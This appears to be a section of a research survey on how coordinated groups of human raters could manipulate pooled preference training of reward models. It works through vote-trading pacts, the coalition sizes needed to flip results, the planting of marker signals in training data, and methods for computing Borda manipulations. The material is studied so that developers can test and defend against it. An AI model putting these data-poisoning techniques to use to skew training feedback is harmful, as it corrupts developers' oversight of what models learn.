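- Rater 2: −1 and 3
- Rater 3: −3 and −3

With honest labels, each query gets one "yes" label out of three, so the system answers "yes" a third of the time. Rater 1's welfare is $\tfrac12\cdot 3\cdot(\tfrac13-\tfrac12)+\tfrac12\cdot(-1)\cdot(\tfrac13-\tfrac12)=-\tfrac16$. Raters 1 and 2 now agree to label both queries "yes".

| Labels from raters 1 and 2 | "Yes" on query 1 | "Yes" on query 2 | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total |
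|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Both keep the pact | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/2 | −1/6 |
| Rater 1 cheats, rater 2 keeps it | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Both members gain, rater 3 pays for it, and total welfare falls from 1/6 to −1/6.

The proof for a lone rater doesn't cover groups because it holds everyone else's labels fixed. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a strategyproof procedure in effect gives each rater a menu of possible impacts, determined only by the other raters' reports, and selects the one that rater likes best. A rater can't improve their own menu, but a partner can by mislabelling. When rater 2 labels query 1 honestly, rater 1 can choose between a "yes" probability of 0 and 1/3 on that query. If rater 2 labels it falsely, the choice is between 1/3 and 2/3.

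Two raters can also trade votes when their stakes are less symmetric than in this example. If they label many queries of both kinds, they can agree on an exchange rate, such as two false labels from one rater for each false label from the other. Some trade then benefits both whenever they disagree about both kinds of query and the ratio between the two stakes differs from one rater to the other, even if one of them cares more about both kinds.

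The trade also works in larger pools, although each member gains less. In a pool of $N$ raters with equal shares, the pact improves each member's welfare by $1/N$, which is 1/3 here and would be 1/100 with a hundred raters. Under majority rule, the same two raters would gain nothing unless their votes changed a result.

Vote trading requires raters to want opposite answers, because a rater has nothing to offer a partner who already agrees. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual preferences in four datasets. People disagreed about the direction of their preferences when comparing language-model responses or judging trolley problems, but mostly about their strength when allocating kidneys or donated food. The first two domains should therefore offer more opportunities for trades, although nobody has looked for them in these data.

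Some pacts raise total welfare. If rater 3's utilities were −1 and −1, the same false labels would raise the total from −1/6 to 1/6. A trade supplies some of the information about intensity that honest labels lack. Without that information, the welfare loss can be large. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. They did not find that pattern in their four datasets, where the loss was limited. A developer who sees only labels can't tell a pact that corrects for ignored intensities from one that exploits a third party who cares just as much.

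### Whether random dictatorship resists groups

Whether raters can gain by trading votes across comparisons depends on when a change of lottery counts as a gain. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) notes that Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem likewise depends on assumptions about how voters compare lotteries.

One cautious approach counts a lottery as better for a rater only if it gives at least as much expected utility under every utility function that fits the rater's ranking. This is equivalent to stochastic dominance, which requires that, for every option, the new lottery gives the rater at least as high a chance of getting that option or one they rank above it. In particular, the chance of the rater's favourite must not fall. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) uses stochastic dominance throughout.

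By this standard, no coalition can gain under a random dictatorship. If the members report honestly, all the probability they control goes to options that at least one of them ranks first. They will all accept a change only if it makes none of those options less likely. But they can move only the probability they control, so any change they make leaves at least one of those options less likely.

The two-rater pact shows what this argument leaves out. Rater 1 ranks the four combinations of answers in the order yes–no, yes–yes, no–no, no–yes. Under a random dictator, yes–no has a one-third chance if everyone is honest and no chance under the pact, so the pact doesn't count as a gain. It would hurt some people with this ranking. For example, someone who valued the combinations at 10, 1, 0 and −1 would average 3 from honesty and only 2/3 from the pact.

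Rater 1, however, values the four combinations at 3, 2, 0 and −1, and averages 2/3 by reporting honestly and 4/3 by following the pact. In the linear model with separate features, a combination is worth the sum of its parts, which rules out values like 10, 1, 0 and −1. So every rater with rater 1's ranking gains from the pact, as long as the partner keeps it. The ordinal guarantee is correct, but it does not protect against such pacts in the setting where pooled training behaves like a random dictatorship.

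Brandt and colleagues use a more demanding definition for groups. For any joint misreport, at least one member must find the honest lottery at least as good under every utility function that fits their ranking. Random dictatorship fails this test because each partner in the pact has some fitting utility function under which the misreport gives a better lottery. If the possible elections include any without a Condorcet winner, in most cases only a dictatorship by one fixed voter passes.

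Ties cause a separate difficulty, because the argument above assumes each member has a single favourite. A rater with two equal favourites could name either one to please a friend. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategyproof.

### Trades among raters with equal stakes

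Two raters can trade votes only if they care more about some comparisons than others, but three can trade even if they care about all of them equally. The evidence comes from judgment aggregation, the study of how groups should combine yes-or-no judgments on a list of propositions. Botan, Novaro and Endriss (2016), in *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, assume that each person wants the result to match their own view on as many propositions as possible and cares equally about all of them.

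They consider rules that treat all propositions alike and do not favour "yes" over "no". Among these, the rules that are safe against one manipulator are exactly those that decide each proposition separately and never reject it because its support has grown. This is voting by issues again. The same rules are also safe against pairs. In a two-person pact, each false vote loses one proposition for the person who casts it and wins one for the partner. To benefit, each member would need the partner to cast more false votes than they do, which is impossible for both at once.

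With three members, unlike with two, one person's sacrifice can benefit two others. In Botan and colleagues' example, five people decide three propositions by majority. Each of the first three people opposes a different proposition and supports the other two, while the last two people oppose all three. Every proposition fails by three votes to two, so each of the first three people disagrees with two of the results. If those three all vote "yes" on everything, every proposition passes by three to two, and each of them disagrees with only one result.

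This is hard to avoid by choosing a different threshold. For logically independent propositions and four or more people, Botan and colleagues prove that three manipulators can sometimes exploit any rule that accepts a proposition once a fixed number of people support it, except the two useless rules that accept everything or reject everything. Under any other such rule, the remaining people can vote in a way that means either all three manipulators must say "yes" for a proposition to pass or a single "yes" from them is enough.

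With only three raters, averaging is vulnerable to vote trading, although majority rule is safe. Suppose the first three people from the example are the only raters and their labels train a pooled model. If they label honestly, each proposition gets a "yes" two-thirds of the time. If they all label everything "yes", the model always says "yes", and all three are better off because each wanted "yes" on two of the three propositions.

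### Whether the members keep the pact

Every pact described here asks its members to label some queries against their own view, which gives each of them a reason to cheat by labeling honestly. If rater 1 cheats while rater 2 keeps the promise, rater 1's welfare rises from 1/6 to 1/3 and rater 2's falls from 1/6 to −1/3. If rater 2 cheats, rater 1 still does better by cheating too, with a welfare of −1/6 instead of −1/3. The pact is a prisoner's dilemma because each member does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating.

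So the pact depends on whether members can check each other's labels. According to *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, legislators want to hide a trade from outsiders. But where votes are public, each partner can see whether the other kept the deal. Raters who can't see one another's labels would have to infer cheating from the finished model. Among three raters, one broken promise cuts the share of "yes" answers on a query from 2/3 to 1/3. Among a hundred, it moves the share by one percentage point, which ordinary variation in training could easily hide.

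Botan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a coalition fragile if members may return to their honest votes after agreeing on a plan, and they show that the rules that are safe against one person are also safe against fragile coalitions of any size. In the five-person example, if one member votes honestly while the other two keep to the plan, that member gets the result they wanted on all three propositions. If two members vote honestly, the third disagrees with the result on every proposition.

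Their theorem covers only coalitions in which every member's false votes are needed. A larger coalition can have more votes than it needs, and then no member gains by leaving alone. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, give an example with three voters who decide three issues by majority. Each voter values a different issue at 4 and the other two at −1 and −2. If they vote honestly, all three issues fail and everyone gets 0. If they all vote for everything, all three pass and everyone gets 1. No single voter can then change a result by defecting.

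The agreement fails if two voters defect together. Voters 1 and 2 both dislike voter 3's issue, and together they can defeat it, which gives each of them 3 and leaves voter 3 with −3. Peleg and Sudhölter prove that honest voting is coalition-proof in a family of rules that includes issue-by-issue majority voting and the coordinate-wise median. This means that if an agreement makes all its members better off, some of them can break it with a further agreement that is itself stable in the same sense.

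Pooled training makes unenforced pacts even harder to sustain, at least under the conditions of Wojtowicz and colleagues' theorem with deterministic labels. Every label moves an average, so no vote is spare, and a member always gains by correcting a false label on a query they care about. Taking the majority label on each pair before training defeated the burying coalition in the previous section, but it also brings back spare votes, and with them pacts that no single member wants to leave.

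All these results assume that members care only about their own welfare. In the two-rater example, cheating raises rater 1's welfare by 1/6 and lowers the partner's by 1/2, so a rater who values the partner's welfare more than a third as much as their own will keep the pact even if no one checks. Friends, colleagues and people who share a cause may well care about each other that much.

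## Estimating how many raters a coalition needs

Even a coalition whose members trust one another can be too small to change the result, because the winner of a large election usually leads by more votes than a few people control. Voting theorists have found that in close contests, under most common voting rules, a group needs about as many members as the square root of the number of voters before it is likely to matter. By that estimate, a coalition needs about 6 raters in a pool of 40, or 100 in a pool of 10,000, which is 1% of the pool.

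This figure applies when a system always gives the response that the reward model scores highest. If the system instead chooses responses in proportion to their fitted probabilities, even the smallest coalition has some influence, but no more than roughly its share of the labels.

### Where the square root comes from

Suppose $n$ raters each independently pick one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random. On average A and B have the same Borda count, but chance will put one ahead. One rater's ranking changes A's lead over B by one or two points in either direction, with a variance of 2. The lead therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n}$, which is about 141 points for 10,000 raters.

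A rater who prefers B and buries A takes one point off A's lead, so 100 such raters can reverse any lead of less than 100 points. The table shows how often a coalition could put B ahead of A when honest rankings would leave B behind.

| Coalition size | Members in a pool of 10,000 | Chance that it can lift B above A |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1\sqrt n$ | 10 | 6% |
| $0.5\sqrt n$ | 50 | 28% |
| $\sqrt n$ | 100 | 52% |
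| $2\sqrt n$ | 200 | 84% |
| $3\sqrt n$ | 300 | 97% |

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved a general version for rules that award points by rank, such as the Borda count. A coalition of $k$ members can close a gap of at most $k$ times the points for first place. The paper uses the central limit theorem to show that the probability of a gap this small is at most of order $k/\sqrt n$. The proof requires a fixed number of options and independent votes. Voters may have different tendencies, but how each voter ranks any two options must be partly random.

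*Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) extended the result to rules that turn each vote into a list of scores, add up the lists and choose the winner using only the order of the totals. Nearly every rule in common use has this form. Xia and Conitzer found that a coalition of about $n^p$ members among $n$ voters, with $p$ below 1/2, can change the outcome with probability at most of order $n^{p-1/2}$.

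*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) proves that the chance that a coalition of $c\sqrt n$ members changes the result rises smoothly with $c$, without reaching 0 or 1 at any finite positive value of $c$. So a developer can't treat a coalition slightly below $\sqrt n$ as harmless. The proof assumes that all voters draw their rankings from one distribution, that every ranking is possible, and that every option keeps a real chance of winning as the electorate grows.

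Mossel and colleagues also give a formula for a coalition size large enough to elect any option with a chosen probability, but it is far too conservative for practical use. With three equally popular options and a target probability of 90%, it gives about $386\sqrt n$ members for a pool of $n$ people, which is more than the entire pool unless $n$ exceeds about 149,000.

Simulations give more useful numbers. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), Walsh tested a rule that eliminates the weakest candidate each round and transfers that candidate's votes. A coalition of about $\sqrt n$ voters, all casting the same ballot, could elect a randomly chosen candidate around half the time. In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), Walsh found that a coalition's chance of success also rises gradually with its size under the veto rule, where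 each voter rejects one candidate.

### What Xia's results add

The strongest results on coalition size come from Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*. For the Borda count and several other common rules, including Copeland and single transferable vote, Xia asked how likely it is that some group of at most $B$ voters could misreport and give every member a better winner. When all rankings are equally likely, the probability is of order

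$$\min\{B/\sqrt n,\;1\}.$$

Until the coalition reaches about $\sqrt n$, each extra member therefore adds a similar amount to its chances.

This also holds under weaker assumptions. Xia lets an imaginary adversary choose each voter's distribution from a given set, and the same formula describes the worst case. Votes must still be independent and the number of options fixed. Each distribution must give every ranking at least some fixed positive probability, and some mixture of the distributions must make all rankings equally likely. The last condition lets the adversary create a close contest. Without it, the formula is still an upper limit on the order of the probability.

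A coalition has much less chance of promoting an unpopular response. Xia proved that, for most rules that award points by rank, the chance of making the last-placed of $m$ options win is of order $(B/\sqrt n)^{m-1}$ when $B$ is below $\sqrt n$. The chance is this small because all the options must be nearly tied. If $B$ is a tenth of $\sqrt n$, it is about 1 in 100 with three options and 1 in a billion with ten, ignoring constants. A few raters can therefore expect to promote a response only if it is already a close runner-up.

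The constants also vary with the voting rule. Slinko, in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*, cites results for one model of random votes, in which a coalition of any size could manipulate about 1/2 of large elections under the Borda count and 3/16 under Copeland. This favours taking the majority label on each pair before training, because a reward model fitted with a free score for each response then follows Copeland. But comparisons between rules may change with the number of responses. Pritchard and Wilson (2007), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, found that rules that award points by rank resist manipulation quite differently with five or six candidates than with three or four.

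### Real leads and repeated chances

The square-root estimate applies to leads that arise by chance. If raters really prefer one response, its lead grows in proportion to the pool, and so does the coalition needed to reverse it. In the earlier example, where 52% of raters rank A first and 48% rank B first, five raters out of 100 could put B on top by burying A. With the same percentages in a pool of 10,000, A leads by 400 points and the coalition needs 401 members, about four times the square root of the pool size.

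Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that this happens in general when voters draw their rankings from one distribution. If a single option has the highest expected score, a coalition that makes up a vanishing share of the pool almost never changes the winner, even if it is much larger than $\sqrt n$. If two or more options tie for the highest, a coalition larger than $\sqrt n$ can almost always choose which of them wins.

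A coalition that "almost never matters" in one contest can still matter somewhere in a large dataset, so a developer needs to know how many contests are close. Unlike an election with one winner, a preference dataset may contain thousands of prompts, and raters will be almost evenly split on some of them. If the coalition's preferred response trails by chance on 1,000 prompts like the one in the table, ten raters out of 10,000 could reverse the order on about 56.

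The coalition would first have to find those prompts. Procaccia and Rosenschein assume that it knows how everyone else voted, but raters usually see only their own labels. The coalition's members could instead falsely rank the rival low on every prompt, but many of those lies would gain them nothing, and some might help a response they dislike.

### Why raters are the unit

Putting the number of labels into the square root would be a mistake because the theorems require independent votes, and labels from one person are not independent. For example, someone who likes short answers will tend to favour them on every prompt.

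Suppose 40 raters supply 250 labels each, and every label concerns the same question, such as whether answers should be short. If each rater takes one side throughout, and each side is equally likely, the typical margin is $250\sqrt{40}$, or about 1,581 labels, which is roughly what six raters supply. If all 10,000 labels were independent instead, the typical margin would be about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ labels, and one rater would have more than enough to change the result.

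The calculation changes when a few raters supply most of the labels. Suppose four raters supply 1,500 labels each, and the other 36 share the remaining 4,000, about 111 each. The typical margin is the square root of the sum of the squared label counts, here 3,073 labels. Two of the heavy raters together supply 3,000, nearly that many, while it would take 28 of the others to match it. The developer should therefore worry about agreements between pairs of its busiest raters. Procaccia and Rosenschein likewise found that, with weighted votes, their conditions depend only on the coalition's total weight, not on how its members divide it.

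The relevant pool may also be much smaller than the whole workforce. If only nine raters label prompts about tenancy law, and labels on other subjects hardly affect the scores for those prompts, the square root of the pool size is three. When the model shares weights across subjects, other labels do affect those scores, so the effective pool is somewhere between the people who label one topic and everyone who labels anything.

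Correlation between raters usually makes a small coalition less effective, because it produces larger margins. If 10,000 raters answer a yes-or-no question with a correlation of 0.01 between any two answers, the standard deviation of the margin rises from 100 votes to about 1,005. A coalition then needs closer to 1,000 members than 100 for an even chance of changing the result. A correlation of this size could arise if a shared influence, such as a news story, typically moved the whole pool to 55–45 in one direction or the other.

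Some kinds of correlation help a coalition instead. Xia also considers an adversary who sees all the votes and may change a fixed fraction of them, however small, before the coalition acts. Under the same conditions as before, even a single voter then has a chance of changing the result, and that chance doesn't shrink as the pool grows, because the adversary can create a near-tie. Raters' opinions may not be correlated in this way, but the result shows that the square-root estimate depends on how votes are correlated. A developer can check for correlation by comparing how much win rates vary between groups of raters with how much they would vary if opinions were independent.

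### Influence in proportion to the coalition's share

The threshold matters much less if the system chooses responses in proportion to their fitted probabilities. In the two-response model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, pooled training gives each rater the same expected welfare as a random draw of labels, so a small coalition has a small effect rather than a small chance of having a large effect.

Their impact formula leads to a limit on that effect. Let a coalition supply a share $w$ of the labels on every query, and let $c_z$ be the fraction of its labels on query $z$ that favour the first response. If the coalition changes this fraction to $c_z'$, the overall share of labels for the first response changes by $w(c_z'-c_z)$. For a rater whose own weights are $\theta_i$, welfare therefore changes by

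$$\Delta U_i = w\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[(c_z'-c_z)\,\alpha_z^\top\theta_i\big]\;\le\; w\,\mathbb{E}_z\big|\alpha_z^\top\theta_i\big|.$$

The inequality holds because $c_z$ and $c_z'$ both lie between 0 and 1. The expectation on the right is the range of utilities that any system could give this rater, from always choosing the response they like less to always choosing the one they like more. So a coalition with 1% of the labels on every query can improve a member's welfare by at most 1% of that range.

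The limit is slightly tighter if honest raters always mark the response they prefer. Each member then already gets the most from their own labels and can gain only from other members' false labels. If member $i$ supplies a share $w_i$, their gain is at most $w-w_i$ of the range. This is zero for a lone rater, which agrees with the theorem that a lone rater has no reason to lie. In a pool of 100, each member of the two-rater pact from the previous section gains 0.01, which is within the looser limit of 0.02.

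This protection weakens if the coalition can choose what to label. When its share $w_z$ varies between queries, the limit becomes $\mathbb{E}_z\big[w_z\,|\alpha_z^\top\theta_i|\big]$. Suppose the coalition supplies 2% of all labels, but these include every label on a topic that makes up 2% of queries. If that topic accounts for half of what a member could gain or lose, the limit is half the range. Developers who rely on this result should therefore check each group's share of the labels on each topic.

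The result also holds only when pooled training matches a random draw of labels. A coalition can have much more influence if the policy chooses among many responses or exaggerates differences in score.

### When a small change in score has a large effect

The other extreme is a system that always gives the top-scored response. A change in scores has no effect until a different response scores highest, and then that response completely replaces the old one. The square-root estimate applies here, provided the scores follow a rule such as the Borda count.

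Most language-model training lies between these extremes because it penalizes drift, with strength $1/\beta$. If a coalition widens the gap between two responses' scores by 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by $e^{0.1\beta}$, or about 2.7 when the penalty strength is 0.1 ($\beta = 10$).

| Penalty strength | Change in odds from a score shift of 0.1 | New share of a response that started at 50% |
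|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | × 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.02 | × 148 | 99.3% |
| Approaching 0 | No upper limit | Approaching 100% |

If 40 raters split evenly over a pair of responses and one of them switches sides, the split becomes 21 to 19 and the fitted gap goes from 0 to $\ln(21/19)$, almost exactly 0.1. In a pool of 10,000, the same shift takes 250 switched labels. Both are 2.5% of the pool, so the coalition needed for a fixed effect on the scores grows in proportion to the pool. This is also true when one response has a real lead.

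The square root is still useful for comparing the coalition's effect with chance. When opinion is evenly split, the fitted gap on one pair varies by about $2/\sqrt n$ between randomly recruited pools, while $k$ switched labels move it by about $4k/n$. The two are equal when $k = \sqrt n/2$, which is 50 raters in 10,000 or about three in 40. A smaller coalition still changes the policy, but by less than the chance variation between pools.

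In a small pool of 40 raters, with a penalty strength of 0.1, typical variation in who is recruited multiplies or divides the odds by about 24. Three coordinated raters would have a similar effect, and the developer could not tell from that pair alone which was the cause. More raters or a stronger penalty would reduce both effects, but more labels from the same 40 people would not make the pool more representative.

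### Experiments with groups that edit their data

Voting theory treats each contest as a count of ballots. Machine-learning researchers study a related question about trained models, which they call algorithmic collective action. In the framework that Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2023, a group of users edits its own data according to a shared plan, and a company trains a model on the mixture of edited and ordinary data. In one such plan, members plant a signal by adding an unusual marker to their data and attaching a label of their choice, so that the trained classifier will give that label to anything with the marker.

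Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended this framework to several groups. If only one group is present and its members can edit both data and labels, their theorem gives

$$\text{success}\;\ge\;1-\xi\cdot\frac{\Delta+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Success is the probability that the classifier gives the chosen label to a random example after the marker is added. The group's share of the data is $\alpha$, and $\xi$ is an upper limit on how often the marker occurs in ordinary data. The number $\Delta$ measures how strongly ordinary data favour another label when the marker is present, and $\varepsilon$ allows for a classifier that doesn't fit the data perfectly.

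A group needs much less data when its marker is rare. Take a perfect fit ($\varepsilon=0$) and the least favourable case for the group ($\Delta=1$). If the marker occurs in 0.1% of ordinary data, a group with 1% of the data is guaranteed at least 90% success. If it occurs in 10%, the group needs half the data for the same guarantee. The formula doesn't include the size of the population. The group's success depends on how much ordinary data it must outweigh wherever its marker occurs, much as a coalition of raters needs fewer members on a topic that few others label.

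Members who can't change labels have a harder task because they can add the marker only to examples that already have the label they want. If ordinary data give that label at least 10% of the time for every input, the guarantee falls from 90% to about 21%. Both figures assume a perfect fit, a marker that appears in 0.1% of ordinary data, and a group that contributes 1% of the data.

Raters usually have the opposite restriction, since they choose the labels but don't write the responses. They could agree to favour every response with some feature, such as a mention of a particular charity, but they would depend on the developer's model to produce that feature. Battiloro and colleagues do not analyse this case. Their setting is closer to feedback collection in which raters also write prompts or sample answers.

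Experiments show that groups can also interfere with each other by accident. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, followed Hardt and colleagues' setup, in which a small language model learns to predict job roles from résumés. Members of each group inserted a special character every 20 words in their résumés and changed their labels to a chosen role. Some groups succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone but only about 25% of the time when a second group was active.

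In one of the conflicts, the groups had chosen different characters and target roles, so neither had an obvious reason to expect a conflict. But the software that splits text into units for the model treated the two characters as identical. The model therefore received contradictory labels for the same marker, and one group needed almost twice as many members as the other to succeed. When two groups used different characters but wanted the same role, neither became much less effective. Coalitions of raters might interfere with each other in a similar way if a reward model represents two features almost identically.

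Karan and colleagues also tested groups of 10, 20 and 50 people on a film recommender. Members gave the highest or lowest rating to ten target films, and the researchers measured how often those films reached users' top-ten lists. Group size affected the outcome more than the similarity of members' tastes did. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other. A promoting group and a demoting group weakened each other, even when the researchers chose members with very different tastes.

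Battiloro and colleagues' theorem accounts for such conflicts with a second penalty, which grows when other groups' edited data often contain the same marker and when those groups have more members who want a different label. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) turned the theory into guarantees for finite datasets. A group can calculate these guarantees with only partial knowledge of the other groups. The researchers checked them on classifiers trained on synthetic and US Census data.

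None of these experiments trained a reward model, and the theory does not transfer directly. Its classifiers return one label, so they behave more like a system that always picks the top-scored response than like a policy with a penalty for drift. In the theory, a group succeeds when the classifier returns the group's chosen label, but raters also care how their false labels affect the model elsewhere. The basic theorems also assume that a group's data look like everyone else's before any editing. Raters who join because they share an opinion will often violate that assumption, although the 2026 work allows for limited differences, with weaker guarantees.

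A developer can test a reward model by selecting a few raters, rewriting their labels according to a plausible plan, and training again. The test should measure how much the policy's answers change at the $\beta$ used in practice, because a small change in score may come with a large change in behaviour. Training on several random samples of honest raters, each the size of the original pool, would show how much of that change could have come just from which raters happened to be recruited.

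## Whether the difficulty of computing a manipulation gives protection

A coalition large enough to change a result still has to work out what its members should report. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have studied whether a voting rule can make that calculation so hard that nobody can find a manipulation even when one exists. The Borda count is hard to manipulate in a precise mathematical sense, but this gives little protection even with ranked ballots, and most of that protection disappears when raters label pairs of responses separately.

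### The problem a coalition has to solve

Researchers usually study the coalitional manipulation problem, which is to decide whether a coalition of known size can cast votes that make its chosen option win, given everyone else's votes. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) pose the problem this way for the Borda count in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*. They count a tie as a win for the coalition, a convention also used in the examples below. The problem does not include the members' own preferences, so it describes a coalition that has already agreed on an aim, not the bargaining that led to the agreement.

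A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Here, a method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed computational difficulty as a safeguard against manipulation. They described a voting rule under which officials can find the winner quickly, but finding a ballot that manipulates the result is NP-hard, even for a voter who knows everyone's preferences. They also showed that a single voter can manipulate many standard rules with little computation. Under the Borda count, for example, the voter puts the favourite first and ranks the rest from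 weakest to strongest, and if that ballot doesn't make the favourite win, no other ballot will.

When critics raised the problem of manipulation of his voting system, Jean-Charles de Borda replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men" (quoted in Menton and Singh, 2011, *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*).

### Which rules are hard to manipulate

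A second manipulator makes the Borda problem much harder because the two ballots must be coordinated. Each member must give one rival no points, another one point, another two, and so on, and no rival's total may exceed the favourite's. Davies and colleagues constructed elections in which the two members must hand out exactly as many points as the rivals can receive without overtaking the favourite. To succeed, the members must find two orderings of the numbers 1 to $n$ that add up, position by position, to a given list of totals. Other researchers had already proved that problem NP-hard.

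Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger proved the same result in 2011. Their proof works with as few as three honest voters, according to *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (Shen, Tang and Deng, 2020).

Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang proved in 2007 that manipulating a Borda election with weighted votes is NP-hard, and Yang and Guo (2013) note in *Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems* that this is true even with only three options. In that case, every member of the manipulating group puts the group's favourite first and chooses which of the two rivals to put second. Each member's whole weight goes to one rival or the other, and dividing a list of numbers into two groups with prescribed totals is NP-hard.

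The difficulty of computing a manipulation varies among other voting rules. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) compares the Copeland rule with the cup rule, a knockout tournament of majority votes. Schulze's rule, which Debian and Wikimedia use, compares options through chains of majority victories. In *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule*, Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues (2013) found that a manipulation of this rule is easy to compute for a coalition of any size. If the coalition can succeed, it can do so with every member casting the same ballot.

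| Rule | Votes | Coalition | Computing a manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Equal | One member | Easy |
| Borda count | Equal | Two members | NP-hard |
| Borda count | Weighted, three options | Any number | NP-hard |
| Copeland | Weighted, four or more options | Any number | NP-hard |
| Cup rule | Weighted | Any number | Easy |
| Schulze's rule | Equal | Any number | Easy |
| Single transferable vote | Equal | One member | NP-hard |

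In this table, "any number" means that the coalition's size is part of the problem, not that every coalition faces a hard case.

Shen and colleagues found that two manipulators facing two honest voters can always succeed if all votes count equally. Each manipulator reverses one honest voter's ballot, then moves the manipulators' preferred candidate to the top. If one honest vote counts for more than the others, finding a successful manipulation becomes NP-hard. They conjecture that Borda manipulation is hard exactly when the coalition has less total weight than the honest voters. If so, it would be hard for almost any realistic coalition of raters.

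### Why hardness protects so little

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no fast method solves the manipulation problem for every election, but one may still solve it for nearly all the elections that occur.

Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed a simple method for manipulating the Borda count, called Reverse, in which coalition members write their ballots one after another. Each member puts the favourite first, then ranks the rivals from the lowest current total to the highest. Davies and colleagues report that Reverse never needs more than one member beyond the minimum. The difficulty of computing a manipulation therefore protects a Borda election only from coalitions that have exactly as many members as they need, since a coalition with one more can find its ballots quickly.

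Davies and colleagues give an example with four options, A to D, and two honest voters, whose ballots give A 3 points, B 4, C 5 and D none. A coalition wants D to win. Under Reverse, the first member's ballot brings A, B and C to 5 points each and D to 3. The second member can raise D to 6 but must give 2 points to one of the others, which then has 7. Reverse therefore needs a third member, although two are enough if one votes D, B, A, C and the other votes D, A, C, B, which leaves all four options with 6 points.

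Reverse fails to find this solution because it fixes each ballot before starting the next. Davies and colleagues proved that a coalition can pool the points from all its ballots, share them out in any order, and then turn the result into valid rankings. They used this to design two other methods. Largest Fit gives the largest remaining score to the rival with the most room. Average Fit also considers how many scores each rival still has to receive.

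They tested the three methods on about 64,000 random elections, with up to 128 options, for which they could compute the smallest successful coalition. In half of them, the votes were independent and every ranking was equally likely. In the other half, the votes were correlated, so that the second voter had an even chance of copying the first.

| Method | Smallest coalition found, independent votes | Smallest coalition found, correlated votes |
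|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 75% | 76% |
| Largest Fit | 83% | 42% |
| Average Fit | 99% | More than 99% |

More options made the problem harder for Reverse, which found the smallest coalition in 94% of the independent elections with four options but only 66% of those with 128. Average Fit still found it in 98% of those with 128. These elections were randomly generated, not drawn from real raters, but a safeguard based on computational difficulty would have to work in typical cases, and here it almost never did. Yang and Guo show that two manipulators can always solve their problem quickly if the options lie along a line and each voter's support falls off on both sides of a favourite point.

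### Labels that need not form a ranking

The difficulty of computing a Borda manipulation depends on each ballot being a ranking. In a ranking, every member has to give the rivals unequal points, so the members have to balance these differences across their ballots. A rater who labels pairs one at a time can instead prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, which gives each of them one win.

Suppose nine raters have compared four responses to one prompt, and a tenth rater wants response p to win. So far p has 12 wins, and x, y and z have 14 each. Nine honest rankings can produce these totals, for example if p comes second in three and third in six while x, y and z rotate through the other places.

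| The tenth rater reports | p | x | y | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p first, then x, y, z | 15 | 16 | 15 | 14 | x wins |
| p first, with x, y and z in a cycle | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | Tie, which goes to p |

Any ranking with p first gives some rival two more wins, for a total of 16, and ranking p lower does even worse. Reporting preferences that form a cycle is the only way to bring p level with its rivals.

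The difference also matters when the system is a policy with no tie-breaking rule. Suppose a Bradley–Terry fit gives each response its own score, so the scores follow the Borda count, and the starting model produces all four responses equally often. At $\beta=10$, the policy produces p 25% of the time after the cycle but about 20% after the ranking.

For larger coalitions, separate labels make the whole problem easy. The argument is new, not a published theorem about the Borda count. Let $t$ members each label every pair once, with equal weight, and always mark p as the winner in its own comparisons. Let $g_x$ be the number of further wins that rival $x$ can take without passing p. Each pair of rivals has $t$ more wins to share between its two responses, and each response has limited room. This is a network-flow problem, like sending goods from depots to shops with limited storage, and standard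 methods solve such problems quickly. A solution exists exactly when every set $S$ of rivals satisfies

$$\sum_{x\in S} g_x\;\ge\; t\,\frac{|S|\,(|S|-1)}{2}.$$

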